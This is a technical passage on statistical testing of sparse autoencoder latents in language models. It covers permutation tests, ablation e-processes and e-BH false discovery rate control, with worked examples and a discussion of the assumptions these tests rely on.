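Label permutation requires no model of the activations or the label. The researcher shuffles the labels across rows many times and computes a p-value from how often a latent's correlation with the shuffled labels is at least as large as its correlation with the real ones. If the rows are independent and the latent is unrelated to the label, every ordering of the labels is equally likely, so the p-value is valid for any distribution.

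A permutation test checks only whether a latent and the label are related at all, so the exclamation-mark latent would count as a correct discovery. Refitting a regression on all the latents after each shuffle doesn't solve this, because shuffling removes the real signals too.

One compromise is to shuffle labels only within groups of similar rows. Shah and Peters note that if the conditioning variable has only two possible values, a researcher can test each group separately and combine the results. For SAE latents, shuffling labels only among reviews of the same film genre would test whether a latent helps predict the label once genre is known. But grouping rows by the exact values of 511 other latents would leave almost every row alone in its group, with no other labels to swap with.

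### Ablations and e-processes

Researchers can also intervene on the network instead of looking for associations. They run the same prompt twice, once normally and once with a latent set to zero, and compare the outputs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that the result is deterministic for a given prompt and intervention. The only randomness comes from sampling the prompts and interventions, so the analysis doesn't need to model the distribution of activations or generate a synthetic copy of them.

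Khera used such pairs to test whether a network needs each latent for a task, and accumulated the evidence in an e-process. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the final balance of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the null hypothesis, and who can't expect a profit if the hypothesis is true. An e-process is a running balance that is an e-value whenever the researcher stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the results so far.

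Here is a simple e-process for ablations. Let $D_t$ be the fall in the network's score on prompt $t$ when the latent is set to zero, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The null hypothesis is that the average fall is zero or negative. For a fixed $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the balance after $n$ independently sampled prompts is

$$E_n = \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 + \lambda D_t).$$

Under the null hypothesis, each factor has an expected value of at most 1, so the balance is an e-process. If every ablation lowers the score by 0.1 and $\lambda = 0.5$, the balance passes 297 after 117 prompts.

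When a latent is already zero, setting it to zero changes nothing, so the factor is 1. The test would therefore need about 2,340 prompts instead of 117 for a latent that is active on 5% of prompts. Exact zeros make the worst-case bound for Gaussian knockoffs useless, but they only increase the number of prompts this test needs.

### Controlling false discoveries with e-BH

Khera used the e-BH procedure from Wang and Ramdas's *False discovery rate control with e-values* (2020) to control the FDR over many latents. With $K$ latents and a target FDR of $\alpha$, e-BH sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th e-value is at least $K/(k\alpha)$, and reports the top $k$ latents.

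Suppose there are ten latents and the target is 0.1. The six largest e-values are in the table, and the other four are below 2.

| Rank $k$ | E-value | Required, $100/k$ | High enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 100 | no |
| 2 | 45 | 50 | no |
| 3 | 36 | 33.3 | yes |
| 4 | 27 | 25 | yes |
| 5 | 18 | 20 | no |
| 6 | 6 | 16.7 | no |

The largest rank that qualifies is 4, so the procedure reports the top four latents, including the two that miss the requirement for their own rank.

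The proof takes only a few lines. If the procedure reports $R$ latents, each has an e-value $E_j$ of at least $K/(\alpha R)$, so $1/R \le \alpha E_j/K$. The false discovery proportion is the sum of $1/R$ over the reported nulls, and therefore

$$\mathrm{FDR} \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{\text{null } j}\mathbb{E}[E_j] \;\le\; \alpha\,\frac{K_0}{K},$$

where $K_0$ is the number of nulls. The expected value of a sum doesn't depend on how its terms are related, so the latents can be dependent in any way. This is useful for SAEs because researchers usually test all the latents on the same prompts, and split latents can have very similar effects. The usual Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for p-values needs independence or a particular kind of positive dependence. Its version for arbitrary dependence divides the target by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/K$, which is about 6.8 for 512 latents.

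Khera first tried the method on an artificial task where the necessary features were known. With a target of 0.05, it made no false discoveries in ten runs, and it found features with larger effects more often. This is encouraging, but a method with a 20% chance of a false discovery in each run would still make none in ten runs about 11% of the time.

In GPT-2 small, the method selected six of the 89 candidates. Under the basic e-BH rule, the sixth-largest e-value must have been at least $89/(6 \times 0.05) \approx 297$. A latent selected alone would have needed an e-value of at least 1,780. Knockoffs need at least 20 discoveries at this target, whereas e-BH can report one latent if the evidence is strong enough. However, e-BH has lower power in many other cases, and Wang and Ramdas acknowledge that p-values often detect more when their assumptions are true.

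### What the ablation test still assumes

Heavy tails matter again if the effects have no upper or lower limit. Shah and Peters mention a theorem by Bahadur and Savage that no useful test of whether a mean is zero can be valid for all distributions. The betting formula also fails, because with $\lambda = 0.5$ an effect below −2 would make the balance negative.

The usual solution is to limit the range of the scores. Asiaee, for example, measures how much of the original behaviour an intervention restores and clips the result to between 0 and 1. But clipping can reverse the sign of an average effect. Suppose that zeroing a latent raises the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.1 on 99% of prompts and lowers it by 20 on the rest. The average change is a fall of 0.10, but clipping the effects at ±1 turns it into a rise of 0.09. Using the probability itself avoids clipping, but then a hundredfold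 fall from 0.001 to 0.00001 changes the score by less than 0.001.

Wang and Ramdas describe an e-value, $\exp(\lambda D - \lambda^2 D^2/2)$, that is valid for effects $D$ of any size. It requires only that $D$ be symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis, which an average effect of zero doesn't guarantee. Large effects can also wipe out the accumulated evidence, since an effect of $10/\lambda$ in the expected direction multiplies it by $e^{-40}$.

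The prompts must be a proper sample from the population the claim is about. Suppose ablating a latent lowers the score by 0.1 on half of all prompt templates and raises it by 0.1 on the other half, so the average effect is zero. If a researcher picks one template at random and generates 200 prompts from it, the balance will reach about 17,000 half the time, easily enough for a false discovery. The researcher must also choose the candidate latents without using the test prompts, because otherwise the bets begin after some of the results are known.

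Small errors can also compound. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) points out that e-BH needs only the null e-values' expectations to sum to at most $K$, so a slight excess for one latent may be harmless. But if biased sampling gives each factor an expected value of 1.01, the expected balance after 500 independent prompts is about 145.

Researchers can still concentrate on prompts or interventions where they suspect a problem, as long as they reweight the results. Asiaee's method for interventions limits the weights by always drawing a fixed share of its samples from the original distribution. If that share is half, no weight exceeds 2.

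### Needed under which ablation?

The result also depends on what the researcher removes and what replaces it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* originally erased everything in the activation vector along a latent's decoder direction, but later subtracted only the latent's own contribution. If a latent contributes 2 along that direction and other latents contribute 5, the original method removes 7 instead of 2. Setting a latent to zero also differs from setting it to its average. When a latent that is almost always active is set to zero, the network may perform badly because it has never processed such a state.

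Guo and colleagues measured how far interventions can depart from ordinary activations. When they added a multiple of a latent's direction to the activations, almost all of the change lay outside the space spanned by differences between the observed prompts. Those prompts could therefore reveal little about the effects of the edits. This is partly because the samples were small. Each group had at most 11 prompts, whose differences could span at most ten dimensions, so the result doesn't show that the network could never produce the edited activations.

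A matched control helps separate the effect of a particular latent from the effect of disturbing the network at all. Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, studied features that distinguished a language model from a version trained further on mathematics. The features were reproducible across random seeds, but in 100 paired ablations their effects were not detectably more specific to the task than those of random controls of the same size. Without such a control, any latent whose removal does slight damage could pass a test that uses enough prompts.

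Even a perfectly controlled ablation test has a different null hypothesis from knockoffs. A latent with the same value on every prompt can't help predict a label, so it is null for knockoffs, but ablating it may make the network fail.

Both tests can miss redundant latents. Two identical latents are both null for knockoffs, as explained earlier, and if either is enough for the task, removing one has no effect. Removing both together would show that the network needs at least one of them, but testing every pair of 89 candidates means testing 3,916 pairs. With e-BH at a target of 0.05, a single pair would then need an e-value of 78,320. In the earlier example with a constant effect of 0.1, that would take 231 prompts, compared with 154 for a single latent among 89, so the main burden is running the ablations for every pair.
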